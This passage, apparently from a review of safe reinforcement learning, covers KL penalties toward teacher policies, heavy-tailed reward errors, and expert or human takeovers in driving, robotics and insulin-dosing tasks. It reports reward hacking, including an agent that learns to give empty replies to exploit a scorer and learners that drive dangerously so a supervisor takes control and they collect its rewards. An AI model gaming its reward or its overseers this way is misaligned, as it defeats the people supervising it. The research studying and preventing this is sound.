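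At 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to give only empty replies. The student then did the same, and the scoring model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because once a transcript contained several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicted more. At 10 nats, the agent gave empty replies only part of the time. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original model higher than the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of cases and higher than the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

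Doubling the conversation's length while keeping the same total budget halved the average divergence per token. But empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the per-token divergence is small, which is a good reason to report the total.

Cohen and colleagues think the agent was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that even that share of real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. This is plausible, but they could not measure it. The experiment shows a learner using a modest budget to push its reference model into a simple pattern that the model then continues. It does not test the claim that reward-maximising policies are themselves simple. It covers one task, with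 three training runs at each budget. The researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had learned little.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator while keeping the KL penalty. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. If one model predicts a dose with probability 0.9 and no dose with 0.1, and another predicts 0.7 and 0.3, the imitator uses 0.7 and 0.1. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that it asks the expert for help.

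If the set contains the true expert, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the expert does, and it gives zero probability to anything the expert never does. The learner's divergence from the expert is then at most its divergence from the imitator, so a budget of 10 nats from the imitator also keeps the learner within 10 nats of the expert. The need for help also fades over time.

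Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic problem. A small ensemble of networks could approximate the set of models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might leave out the model that matters. The method also needs an expert to be available whenever the learner stops, so it resembles the takeovers in the next section more than an ordinary penalty.

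### What carries over to a Gaussian controller

The triangle-inequality example applies directly here, because a cloned controller assigns some probability to doses the expert would never give. The theorem does not apply directly, because it requires an imitator that can represent "behave normally until this event, then maximise reward", and a typical controller reads the current state and outputs a mean and a standard deviation.

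Restricting the learner's policy to a single bell curve gives some protection. Suppose harmful doses begin eight standard deviations above the teacher's mean. By the two-outcome inequality, a divergence of 0.5 nats at one decision would let a learner whose policy can take any shape give a harmful dose up to 1.7% of the time. With a single bell curve, the limit is about five times in a million, because the learner can only shift or widen the whole curve.

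Part of the theorem's reasoning still applies. A good imitator should be unsure in situations it has never seen, and a learner can exploit that uncertainty. This can happen with a Gaussian process teacher in states far from the demonstrations.

Small deviations that the penalty permits can also add up. A controller that gives slightly too little insulin at every step stays close to its teacher in each decision while the patient's glucose drifts out of the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied this case in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The learner was trained on a flawed reward that put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health, and was evaluated on the patient's health. The study compared the usual penalty on actions with penalties on occupancy, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

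| Training method | True reward in the glucose task (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Teacher alone | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 |

The chi-squared divergence is the average probability ratio minus 1, so it penalises large ratios as the Rényi divergence of order 2 does. The KL penalty on actions prevented a disaster but gave no improvement over the teacher. In a traffic simulator, however, it scored −1.33 (again in thousands), better than the teacher's −2.28 and close to the best occupancy penalty's −1.15. Each figure is the median of five runs at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the weight this way.

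Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any fixed penalty on action probabilities, there is a task in which a policy improves the penalised score but does worse than the teacher on the true reward. In their example, the teacher has a small probability at each step of moving from a good state to a bad one, from which it can't return. With γ = 0.99, this probability is 1% for the teacher and 2% for the learner. The divergence is only 0.004 per step, but the learner stays in the good state half as long on average.

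Occupancy penalties don't always work either. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) trained three policies in each of four small grid worlds: a safe one, one that exploited a flawed reward, and one that maximised the true reward. It then tested whether any penalty weight would score the third above the other two. With a KL penalty on occupancy, one type of policy had such a weight in all ten runs in one world, but in no runs in the other three. For a second type, such a weight existed in 40%, 50%, 0% and 0% of runs across the four worlds, and the chi-squared version did only slightly better. The test ranks three finished policies, so training with the penalty might still find a useful compromise between them.

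### When rewards have rare, extreme errors

How much harm a flawed reward does under a KL penalty depends on how large its errors can get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learner's reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. They prove that if U has a heavy tail under the teacher, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, some policy has an arbitrarily high average U and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the teacher.

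In the proof, the learner raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. Suppose the teacher's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and c is 10. At t = 1,000, the learner gets such rewards 1% of the time, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 100,000, it gets them 0.01% of the time, with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. The average reward rises by at least about 10 in both cases. If the teacher's rewards had a light tail instead, with a chance of e^−t, the same gain at t = 1,000 would require a divergence of 9.9 nats.

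If the extreme rewards are errors, the true value hardly changes, since the learner behaves like its teacher nearly all the time. "Catastrophic" therefore means that the reward no longer measures anything, not necessarily that accidents are frequent. The failure-rate bound still applies, and at 0.0024 nats it is tight. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. As Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, which policy a learner finds depends on how training goes.

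With light tails, the penalty does help, because a small divergence allows only a small gain in U. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. For example, suppose the true value V and the error X are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. At α = 1, the reweighting formula raises the average of each by 1, so half of the gain in U is a gain in true value.

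The gain in true value can disappear if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe an error that averages zero at every true value but varies only when the true value is mediocre. Selecting for very high U then picks out mediocre outcomes with large positive errors.

The scores from two language reward models looked mostly light-tailed in a test for heavy tails. An adversarial search then looked for high-scoring inputs. If the policy used the best one 1% of the time, the divergence would rise by 13 nats and the average reward by only 0.026. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

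Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the gain in reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails. They then trained a language model on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. The score from a stronger, independent reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. The same pattern appeared when the model attacked an unaltered reward model with strings of tokens. But all the penalties had the same weight, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

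Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward also prevents the problem, and the sparse reward of 0 or 1 is bounded. The critic's estimates may be unbounded, so capping them, as RLPD does with layer normalisation, is useful here too. Even then, false successes become more common. Suppose the teacher earns a reward in 12% of episodes, and a faulty sensor causes 1 in 100 of those rewards. The optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the probability of every rewarded episode by the same factor, so false successes remain 1 in 100 of the rewarded episodes. But as rewarded episodes rise from 12% toward 100% of all episodes, false successes rise from 0.12% to nearly 1% of all episodes.

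## How can an expert keep the learner safe while it explores?

The penalties described so far make harmful actions less likely, but they cannot stop one that the learner has already chosen. An expert can stop it by replacing the action, mixing it with a safer one or taking control for the rest of the episode. However, someone may still get hurt if the expert doesn't recognise danger in time, and the learner may be unsafe once the expert leaves.

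### A guardian that takes over

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, based their method on driving lessons, in which a student drives and an instructor takes the controls when something goes wrong. The instructor in their method, EGPO, is a trained policy that gives a probability E(a|s) to every action. Each training step works as follows:

1. The learner proposes an action a.
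2. If E(a|s) is at least a threshold η, the car carries out a. Otherwise the expert picks an action, the car carries that out instead, and the algorithm records an intervention.
3. The transition goes into the replay buffer.
4. SAC updates its critics and actor, with two additions described below.

For continuous actions such as steering, E(a|s) is a probability density, so the learner's freedom depends on how sure the expert is. Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1, the expert's mean is 0 and η is 0.05. If the expert's standard deviation is 0.1, the learner can deviate from the mean by about 0.3, but if it is 0.5, the learner can use the full steering range. An expert that is rightly unsure in unfamiliar states therefore protects the learner least there.

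The first addition to SAC deals with actions that the guardian blocked. The buffer shows what happened after the expert's action, but nobody knows what the learner's action would have led to, so the critic has to guess. EGPO borrows a remedy from conservative Q-learning, an offline method, and adds this term to the critic's loss:

β × (average Q(s, a_learner) − average Q(s, a_expert)).

The averages cover only states in which the expert had control. Peng and colleagues set β to 3, so if the critic's estimate is 7 for the learner's swerve and 5 for the expert's braking, the term adds 3 × (7 − 5) = 6 to the loss. Training then lowers the estimate for the swerve and raises the one for braking.

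The second addition keeps the learner from relying on its guardian. A learner that keeps acting dangerously makes the guardian, a skilled driver, take over, and it collects the rewards the guardian earns. EGPO therefore sets a limit of 20 interventions per episode. A separate critic predicts future interventions, and the actor's loss includes this prediction times a multiplier λ, as in the constrained problems described earlier. A PID controller sets λ from the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing.

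Without the limit on interventions, the learner drove straight toward the edge of the road and never reached its destination alone. The full method succeeded in 85% of test drives. The success rate fell to 67% with a simpler update for λ and to 80% without the conservative term.

### How loose is the safety guarantee?

Peng and colleagues prove a bound on the danger during training. They assume that in every state, the expert's chance of taking an unsafe action is at most ε. The expected number of unsafe actions under the guardian, with later ones discounted, is then at most

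ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK′/(1 − γ)),

where K′ is the size of the largest set of actions that the guardian permits in any state. With ε = 0.0001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.1 and K′ = 1, this is 0.01 × (1 + 10 + 99), or 1.1. The corresponding limit for the expert driving alone is 0.01, so the guarantee allows 110 times as much risk with the learner at the wheel. If an episode ends at its first accident, the discounted number of accidents can't exceed 1, and a bound of 1.1 rules out nothing.

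Most of this looseness comes from the proof, and a more direct argument from the same assumptions gives a bound of 0.11. The expert assigns every permitted action a density of at least 0.1 and all unsafe actions a total probability of at most 0.0001. The unsafe actions that the guardian permits therefore fill at most 0.001 of the action space. The proof assumes the learner's density never exceeds 1, so the learner picks one of these actions with probability at most 0.001. Adding the expert's own 0.0001 gives 0.0011 per step, and dividing by 1 − γ gives 0.11. But a learner that steers with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a peak density of about 4, so even this bound may not hold for a real steering policy.

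The assumption about the expert is harder to fix. The expert has to be nearly safe in every state, including states reached only through the learner's mistakes. An instructor who takes over when a car is already sliding toward a wall can't save it. The expert in the driving tests also did not meet the ε in this example. It averaged 1.26 collisions per episode of at most 1,500 steps, or at least 0.0008 per step.

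### Results with a trained expert

Peng and colleagues tested EGPO in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. The learner trained on 100 roads for about 200,000 steps, equivalent to 11 hours of driving, and then drove alone on 50 new ones. It earned a reward for progress and 20 points for arriving.

With the guardian in place, collisions during training stayed near zero per episode. In tests without the guardian, the learner's success rate was 85%, against 86% for its expert and 68% for SAC with a collision penalty. It averaged 0.56 collisions per test drive, compared with 8.68 for SAC and 2.21 for SAC with a cost limit. The learner was safer than its expert, but without the guardian it still collided about once every two drives.

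A behavioural clone of the expert had only 0.13 collisions per drive, but it drove at 15 km/h, compared with 28 km/h for EGPO, and succeeded in 57% of drives.

These counts exclude any crashes during the expert's own training, which Peng and colleagues did in the same simulator with PPO and a cost limit. EGPO also needs a good expert. When they replaced it with experts that succeeded 60% or 30% of the time, the learner had more collisions during training and earned lower returns.

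### Guarding with an imperfect teacher

A switch based on the teacher's action probabilities can also block the learner when its action is better than the teacher's. Suppose the teacher always follows a slow car, and the learner tries to overtake it. The teacher gives overtaking a low probability, so the switch hands control to the teacher every time, and the learner never finds out whether overtaking works.

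Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, base the switch on value instead. In their method, TS2C, the teacher takes over if

V_teacher(s) − average Q_teacher(s, a_learner) > ε.

Here V_teacher is the expected return if the teacher drives, and Q_teacher is the expected return if the learner chooses one action and the teacher drives from then on. ε is now a tolerance for lost return. If the expected return is 30 points with the teacher driving and 31 if the learner overtakes before handing back control, the learner can overtake. The teacher also takes over when several critics' estimates for the learner's action differ too much, since this suggests an unfamiliar situation.

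Xue and colleagues prove that the mixture of teacher and learner earns at most ε/(1 − γ) less than the teacher alone. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 10 points. To cover safety, they subtract w points from the reward for each collision, and the training cost C then satisfies

C(mixture) ≤ C(teacher) + ε/(w(1 − γ)) + (J_r(mixture) − J_r(teacher))/w.

With w = 5, the middle term allows two more collisions than the teacher would have, plus one more for every five points of extra reward. The safety guarantee therefore weakens as the mixture gets better at the task.

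In MetaDrive, TS2C reached good performance within 200,000 steps with teachers of high, medium and low skill, while EGPO did much worse with the medium and low ones. TS2C also had fewer collisions during training. But it needs a critic for the teacher. Before the student starts, the teacher drives alone with random noise added to its actions, so that the critic's training data covers more situations. On a real road, this would be risky with a mediocre teacher. The rule for switching control between teacher and student also needs a reward, and its proof assumes that the teacher's values are exact.

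### When a person holds the controls

A human supervisor doesn't need to be trained in a simulator or to supply probabilities. In a small trial by Peng and colleagues, a person guarded an EGPO learner on a single road. The learner reached 90% success after 15,000 steps and about six collisions, while SAC with a cost limit reached 94% after 185,000 steps and about 450 collisions.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, then built a method around human takeovers that needs no reward. In this method, HACO, the supervisor presses a paddle beside the steering wheel to take control. The critic learns to rate the person's action above the one it replaced, and Bellman updates without a reward pass these ratings back to earlier states. The learner also pays a cost at the first step of each takeover:

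1 − cos(angle between the learner's action and the person's action).

The cost is 0 if the learner's and supervisor's actions point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Li and colleagues vary the cost this way because people react late. By the time the supervisor presses the paddle, the learner may already be steering back onto the road, and a flat cost would penalize that correction. With a flat cost of 1, the learner didn't move from its starting point. With no cost, it drove toward the edge of the road so that the person would take over. They trained each of these two variants only once.

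Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, simplify the critic further. Their method, PVP, trains the critic to output +1 for the person's action in a takeover and −1 for the learner's. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps before a demonstrated action gets a value of about 0.9. Setting values directly avoids two problems with rewards. A blocked action has no next state, so the Bellman equation can't assign it a penalty. And a reward of +1 for the person's actions teaches the learner to misbehave until the person takes control. In a preliminary experiment with such rewards, the learner learned nothing useful.

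Both studies used MetaDrive and reported the same results for SAC, so we can compare collisions per step as well as in total:

| Method | Training steps | Collisions in training | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Collisions per test drive, alone | Success alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with collision penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 82 |
| SAC with cost limit | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 73 |
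| HACO, original study | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 83 |
| HACO, in the PVP study | 40,000 | 130 | 3.3 | 1.65 | 14 |
| PVP | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 86 |
| Person driving alone, in the PVP study | 30,000 | 39 | 1.3 | 0.39 | 97 |

Human takeovers cut total collisions by a factor of 21 to 92 relative to SAC with a penalty, mostly because training was shorter. Per step, the best result is less than three times better than SAC's, and HACO's result in the PVP study was worse than SAC's. However, SAC's average includes hundreds of thousands of late steps by a policy that had already learned to drive, so the per-step comparison understates how much a person helps at the start. Comparing the same early steps would be fairer.

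The two results for HACO are very different. The original study used a steering wheel, while the PVP study used a keyboard and ran HACO only once. The supervisors may have differed too. Peng, Mo and colleagues blame HACO's single replay buffer, in which the learner's own transitions soon outnumber the person's. PVP draws half of each batch from takeovers, just as RLPD draws half from recordings. Whatever the cause, the results of a human-guarded method can depend heavily on details that a description of the algorithm leaves out.

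How well a person can guard the learner also depends on how it chooses actions. SAC explores by sampling random actions, and supervisors complained that such cars wobbled and suddenly veered toward the roadside. PVP uses a policy that always picks the same action in a given state. In CARLA, another driving simulator, a version of PVP built on SAC succeeded in 20% of test drives, compared with 73% for the usual version. On a five-point scale where higher scores mean less stress, supervisors gave PVP 4.7 and HACO 2.3. An entropy bonus therefore makes the learner harder to supervise, in addition to the harm that random actions do directly.

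Supervising the learner with these methods is demanding. Peng, Mo and colleagues assume that the supervisor is attentive throughout training and always demonstrates good actions. In HACO, the supervisor had control for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps over about 50 minutes. With a real car, the supervisor would also be inside during any crash. The learner also picks up the supervisor's habits. Li and colleagues' supervisors usually slowed the car down to rescue it, and the learner came to drive slowly and yield too often at intersections.

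### Takeovers on real robots

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to real robot arms. Their system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and trains with RLPD, while a person watches and corrects the arm with a hand-held controller. The reward is sparse, given only when a classifier detects from the camera images that the task is complete.

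The robots assembled parts of a computer motherboard, flipped an object in a pan and fitted a timing belt with two arms. Success rates were close to perfect on almost all the tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Policies trained only to imitate people, using the same amount of human data, succeeded about half as often on average and took 1.8 times as long. Luo and colleagues found the corrections crucial on the hardest tasks.

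In HIL-SERL, however, the person mainly teaches, and a low-level controller provides much of the physical protection. For tasks with contact, the controller makes the arm move as if a spring were pulling it toward a target, and it limits the target's position so the arm can't push too hard. Luo and colleagues say this controller must be safe enough for the learner to try random actions. That works for a robot arm at a workbench, but no equally simple limit makes every insulin dose harmless.

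Later work has focused on learning more from each correction. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which shapes the critic around the person's actions, compares its method with HIL-SERL and SiLRI on five tasks with a real arm. It measures success without help, the amount of human intervention and how quickly the task is completed, none of which shows how often training caused damage. According to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), researchers now also use human takeovers to fine-tune vision-language-action models and to help diffusion policies when those policies are uncertain.

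### Blending a controller with the learner

An expert can also share control with the learner instead of taking over. RL-AR, the algorithm by Tian and colleagues that sets insulin doses, blends the actions of SAC and a model predictive controller. The controller is limited to plans that keep its predicted states within the safety bounds. A small neural network sets the controller's share of the blend, β(s), for each state. SAC learns as usual, while the network adjusts β(s) to raise the lower of the two critics' value estimates for the blended action.

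Suppose the controller's share, β, starts at 0.95. If the controller proposes 4 units of insulin and the untrained learner proposes 10, the patient gets 4.3 units. If the critics later assign higher values to the learner's doses than to the controller's in that state, β falls there and the learner's proposals get more weight.

Rare states seldom appear in the training batches, so β mostly stays near its starting value there, which protects the learner. The update does not measure how familiar a state is to the learner. The protection is not guaranteed, because a neural network's updates in common states can also change its output in rare ones.

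Tian and colleagues' failure counts, some of which appeared earlier, cover the first 100 training episodes and average over five runs. They also tested SEditor, which learns a second policy that edits unsafe actions, and a residual policy built on the controller:

| Method | Glucose | Glucose, two hormones | Chemical reactor | Balancing a pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
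| Residual policy | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| SEditor | 6.8 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 17.4 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100 | 21.8 |
| SAC | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

No failures in 500 episodes per task is a strong result, though compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6% per episode. The experiment shows that a learner can improve on a safe controller without giving up the controller's safety. It doesn't show that blending improves safety, because the controller alone also had no failures. After training, RL-AR clearly outperformed the controller, and it matched SAC's return on the pole task and exceeded it on the other three.

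The patient's safety therefore depends on how accurate the controller's model is. To test this, Tian and colleagues changed two parameters of the simulated patient but left the controller's model unchanged. Failures appeared only when both parameters were at or below three-eighths of the values in the model. All of them began with the controller, whose model no longer matched the patient, and the learner eventually corrected the controller's mistakes. RL-AR was still as safe as the controller alone, which was itself unsafe at this level of mismatch.

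Blending can also fail because the average of two safe actions isn't always safe, though this weakness may not show up in these tasks. If a controller steers left around an obstacle and the learner steers right, an even blend steers straight into it. Insulin doses are less prone to this because a dose between two safe ones is usually safe too.

Tian and colleagues prove that if SAC converges to a single best policy, the best β is 0, which means the learner acts alone. But RL-AR deploys the blended policy, so the controller can stay in place for as long as the system runs. This avoids the sudden loss of protection when a guardian is removed, although β may already be low in states where the learner overestimates how good its actions are.

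### Corrections without a limit

The residual policy in the table used the same controller as RL-AR but still failed in 3.6% to 7.8% of episodes. It adds a learned correction to the controller's action, with no weight to shrink that correction while the critic is unreliable. If the critic overrates large doses, the correction can add several units at once.

Padalkar (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, found a similar problem in a simulated robot that had to pass through a narrow gap. The residual learner explored equally in every direction, so it often hit the walls and crossed into a forbidden zone. Padalkar's guided method explores less where the human demonstrations agree closely, as they do in the gap, and enforces hard limits on the robot's position. It avoided both failures and succeeded from the first episodes. Hand-written safety filters also kept the residual learner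 from colliding, but the learner often got stuck at the gap. On a real robot, the guided method learned to join two electrical connectors in about 45 episodes on average.

Both RL-AR and Padalkar's method vary the learner's freedom by state. Cao (2025), in *Dynamic Action Interpolation*, varies it only with time. The executed action at step t is

(1 − α(t))a_expert + α(t)a_learner, where α(t) = min(t/T, 1).

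Here α is the learner's share, not a temperature. If T is 100,000, the learner's share after 50,000 steps is 50% in every state, including states the learner has never visited. After 100,000 steps the expert's share is zero, whether or not the learner can manage alone. The method is appealing because it takes a few lines of code and works with any actor-critic algorithm.

Cao tested it on four simulated walking and running robots, with a behavioural clone as the expert and TD3 as the learner. After 250,000 steps, returns were 160% higher on average than with TD3 alone. Much of that average comes from a humanoid robot, which gained 434%, while the other three gained 50% to 87%. After a million steps, the average gain was 53%. These results cover learning speed and final skill, but Cao doesn't count falls during training, so the experiments can't show whether a fixed schedule protects a real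 robot.

### A guide trained for safety beforehand

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), Yang, Simão and colleagues move the dangerous part of training to a simulator or a laboratory. There they train a guide that receives a cost for every unsafe event and a small reward for the distance it moves, so it learns to explore widely while keeping its cost below a limit. The guide gets no task reward and no information about the student's later task, so one guide can help students with many different tasks.

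The student then learns the real task with SAC under a limit on expected cost, enforced by the usual multiplier λ, which rises while the student is over the limit. Yang and colleagues also use λ as the weight on a KL penalty toward the guide π₀. With SAC's entropy term, this again amounts to a reward at each step of

r + λ ln π₀(a|s).

Suppose the guide's log-probability is −0.5 for braking and −3 for accelerating. At λ = 0.4, accelerating earns 1 point less than braking, and at λ = 0.04 it earns only 0.1 less. The student stays close to the guide while its own behavior is unsafe, and follows the task reward once its behavior is safe. Unlike a fading penalty, this rule reduces the guide's influence only after the student has learned to behave safely.

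If the best policy for the task uses all of its permitted cost, λ has to stay above zero to hold the student at the limit, so the guide keeps influencing a student that no longer needs it. *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the work, argued that the guide's influence vanishes as the student becomes safe, but that is true only if the cost limit stops constraining the student.

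A penalty in the loss doesn't protect the student during the first episodes, so the guide can also take control. The student starts each episode, and after the first unsafe event the guide acts until the episode ends. Because the guide and the student choose different actions, the algorithm weights each stored transition by how likely the student was to take that action relative to the policy that took it, and keeps the weights within fixed limits.

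Yang and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. They used three layouts of increasing difficulty and ten runs per method. Only their method and EGPO kept the average cost below the limit throughout training. SAC with a cost limit and constrained policy optimisation both exceeded it early on, and pretraining them on a version of the task without the goal reward did not make them safe. Training was also unsafe in the two harder layouts when the guide took over at random, with a probability that fell over time, instead of stepping in after an unsafe event.

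They also removed parts of the method one at a time. When only the student explored, it ended up safe but broke the limit early in training, even with the penalty toward the guide. When only the guide explored, training was safe but the student did not learn a safe and effective policy. Replacing the adaptive weight on the KL penalty with a fixed or steadily falling one slowed the student's learning but didn't change its safety. So the takeovers, not the KL penalty, seem to have kept early training safe.

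The penalty toward the guide may matter more once the student acts alone. At that stage, Yang and colleagues' student stayed below the cost limit but EGPO's did not, even though EGPO's expert had been trained on the actual task. Yang and colleagues credit the penalty. However, their student also had a direct limit on unsafe events, while EGPO's had a limit only on interventions, which could also explain the result.

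These tests use a weak definition of safety. The limit applies to the average cost per episode, and the guide steps in only after something unsafe has happened. That may be acceptable for a robot that brushes against a vase, but not for a patient whose first episode of severe low blood sugar could be fatal. A guide for such a patient would have to predict danger and act before it occurs, as the controller in RL-AR does.

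The guide must also train with the same dangers it will face in the real task. Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the controlled environment stays safe in the real task if the same actions lead to the same safety costs in both. The proof no longer applies if real patients react to insulin differently from simulated ones. The comparison also leaves out all unsafe events in the guide's own training. This is reasonable if those events happened in a simulator, but not if they happened to a real robot in a laboratory.

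## Can a foundation model serve as the teacher?

A foundation model could replace the guides in the previous section on many tasks, because its training data include descriptions of how people drive, walk and use tools. But a language model produces text, which someone has to turn into guidance a learner can use. The model may also give wrong answers with high confidence, and it may take a second to answer while the learner acts many times a second.

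### Turning an answer into guidance

A foundation model can guide a learner with a single action, a distribution over actions, a controller it writes, or a score. A single action is the easiest to request, but like the output of a deterministic controller, it doesn't work with a KL(π‖π₀) penalty.

Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, obtained a distribution by asking the same question several times. A language model with 7 billion parameters answered freely, and simple rules matched each answer to a legal action in a text game. The prior probability of an action is then

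p(a|s) = Σ p(a|o) × LLM(o|s),

summed over the possible answers o. "Go to the kitchen" and "walk into the kitchen" would both count toward the same action.

Yan and colleagues estimated this distribution from five answers per state. They trained one of their learners, a smaller language model, using PPO with a KL penalty toward those five answers. It did significantly better with the penalty than without it, but was sensitive to the penalty's weight.

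A second learner picks one of the five proposals with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Yan and colleagues prove that this approaches the reweighted policy π₀ exp(Q/α)/Z as the number of proposals grows, but with only five, the difference can be large. In the earlier two-action example, the best policy at α = 0.1 takes action B 99.8% of the time. The teacher takes B only 2% of the time, so the chance that B appears among five proposals is 1 − 0.98⁵, and the learner can choose it at most 9.6% of the time.

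Even so, the combination worked much better than the language model alone. On text games about household chores, the model scored 0.19 by itself and 0.62 when a trained critic chose among five of its proposals. On chores absent from the critic's training, the score rose from 0.04 to 0.38. In a cooking game, an offline learner restricted to the model's proposals learned to deliver a salad from about 1,000 recorded steps, while the same algorithm without the restriction failed with 12,000 steps and succeeded with 24,000.

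### How much to trust the advice

The probabilities in such a prior are useful only if the model is less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, tested one way to achieve this. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on correct moves in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. They then ran it several times per state with different random parts of the network switched off, averaged the action probabilities, and calculated the entropy H of the average. The agent acted according to

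(1 − H) × p_model(a|s) + H × π(a|s),

which needs H to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are two actions and we measure H in bits. If every run gives the first action a probability of 0.99, H is 0.08 and the model has 92% of the influence. If half the runs give it 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the average is an even split, so H is 1 and the model has no influence. Each run is as confident as before, so a single run would not reveal the disagreement.

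A PPO learner with this guidance earned more reward than learners with uncalibrated advice, advice whose weight faded steadily, or no advice. But all training runs used the same random seed, so luck may explain part of the difference. Repeated runs of the teacher with parts of its network switched off can also agree on a wrong answer, and this method was one of those that left the teacher overconfident on Rudner and colleagues' door task. BERT had also trained on at least 15,000 correct moves in these same grid worlds, so the results don't show that the method would work for a model without such training.

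### Asking without waiting

*Found-RL* (Qu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated cars with advice from a vision-language model that has a billion parameters. That model processes 1.26 images per second, while the learner's 3.8-million-parameter network can process about 500. A car moving at 10 metres per second would travel about 8 metres between the larger model's answers.

Found-RL therefore keeps the simulator running while the model prepares its answers. At every step, each simulated car sends a request to a shared queue, with a bird's-eye image and details such as the car's speed and route. A server collects requests until a batch is full or a short time limit runs out, then runs the model on the whole batch. Each answer includes the car and step numbers, so the program can store it with the right transition in the replay buffer. A flag m is 1 if an answer is available and 0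 otherwise, and the guidance losses skip transitions where m is 0.

Because the learner trains off-policy, advice that arrives ten seconds late is still a valid label for the state the car was in ten seconds earlier. But the car has already acted by then, so a teacher this slow can improve later driving but cannot stop a dangerous action.

The paper states a general objective that adds a score from the model to the reward and subtracts β KL(π‖π_VLM), where π_VLM is the model's action prior. But its experiments test two losses based on single suggested actions and a reward based on a score, not this KL penalty.

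Value-margin regularization (VMR) changes the critic by adding the loss

m × (Q(s, a_VLM) − (Q(s, a) + Δ))²,

where a_VLM is the suggested action, a is the action in the buffer and Δ is a fixed margin. This term treats Q(s, a) as a constant. If Q(s, a) is 5 and Δ is 1, the loss pulls the value of the suggestion toward 6, whether it was 4 or 8 before. The critic can therefore learn to prefer the teacher's actions before the learner has earned any reward for them.

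If the VMR loss kept its full weight, it would permanently inflate the critic's estimates. Suppose the learner already copies the teacher, so a and a_VLM are the same. The loss still pushes the value of that action above its current level, and only the Bellman loss counteracts this. If VMR has weight λ, the two losses balance when Q is 2λΔ above its Bellman target. That target includes the next state's inflated value, so the excess builds up to 2λΔ/(1 − γ). With λ = 0.1, Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, it reaches 20.

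Qu and colleagues therefore reduce the weight along a cosine curve:

λ(p) = λ_end + (λ_start − λ_end) × (1 + cos(πp^κ))/2,

where p is the fraction of the schedule completed. With κ = 1 and λ_end = 0, the weight is 85% of its starting value after a quarter of the schedule, 50% halfway through and 15% after three quarters. A κ below 1 makes it fall sooner.

Advantage-weighted action guidance (AWAG) changes the actor instead, with the loss

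−m × g × w × log π(a_VLM|s).

Here g is the Q-filter from earlier, which is 1 only if the critic rates the suggestion above the learner's own action. The weight w is exp(A/2), capped at 20, where A is the suggestion's rating minus the action's rating. A suggestion rated 2 points higher gets a weight of 2.7, and one rated 6 or more points higher gets the full 20. Without g and w, this would be the forward KL penalty toward a deterministic teacher. An untrained critic can do more harm here than with VMR, because it may discard good suggestions or give bad ones a very large weight.

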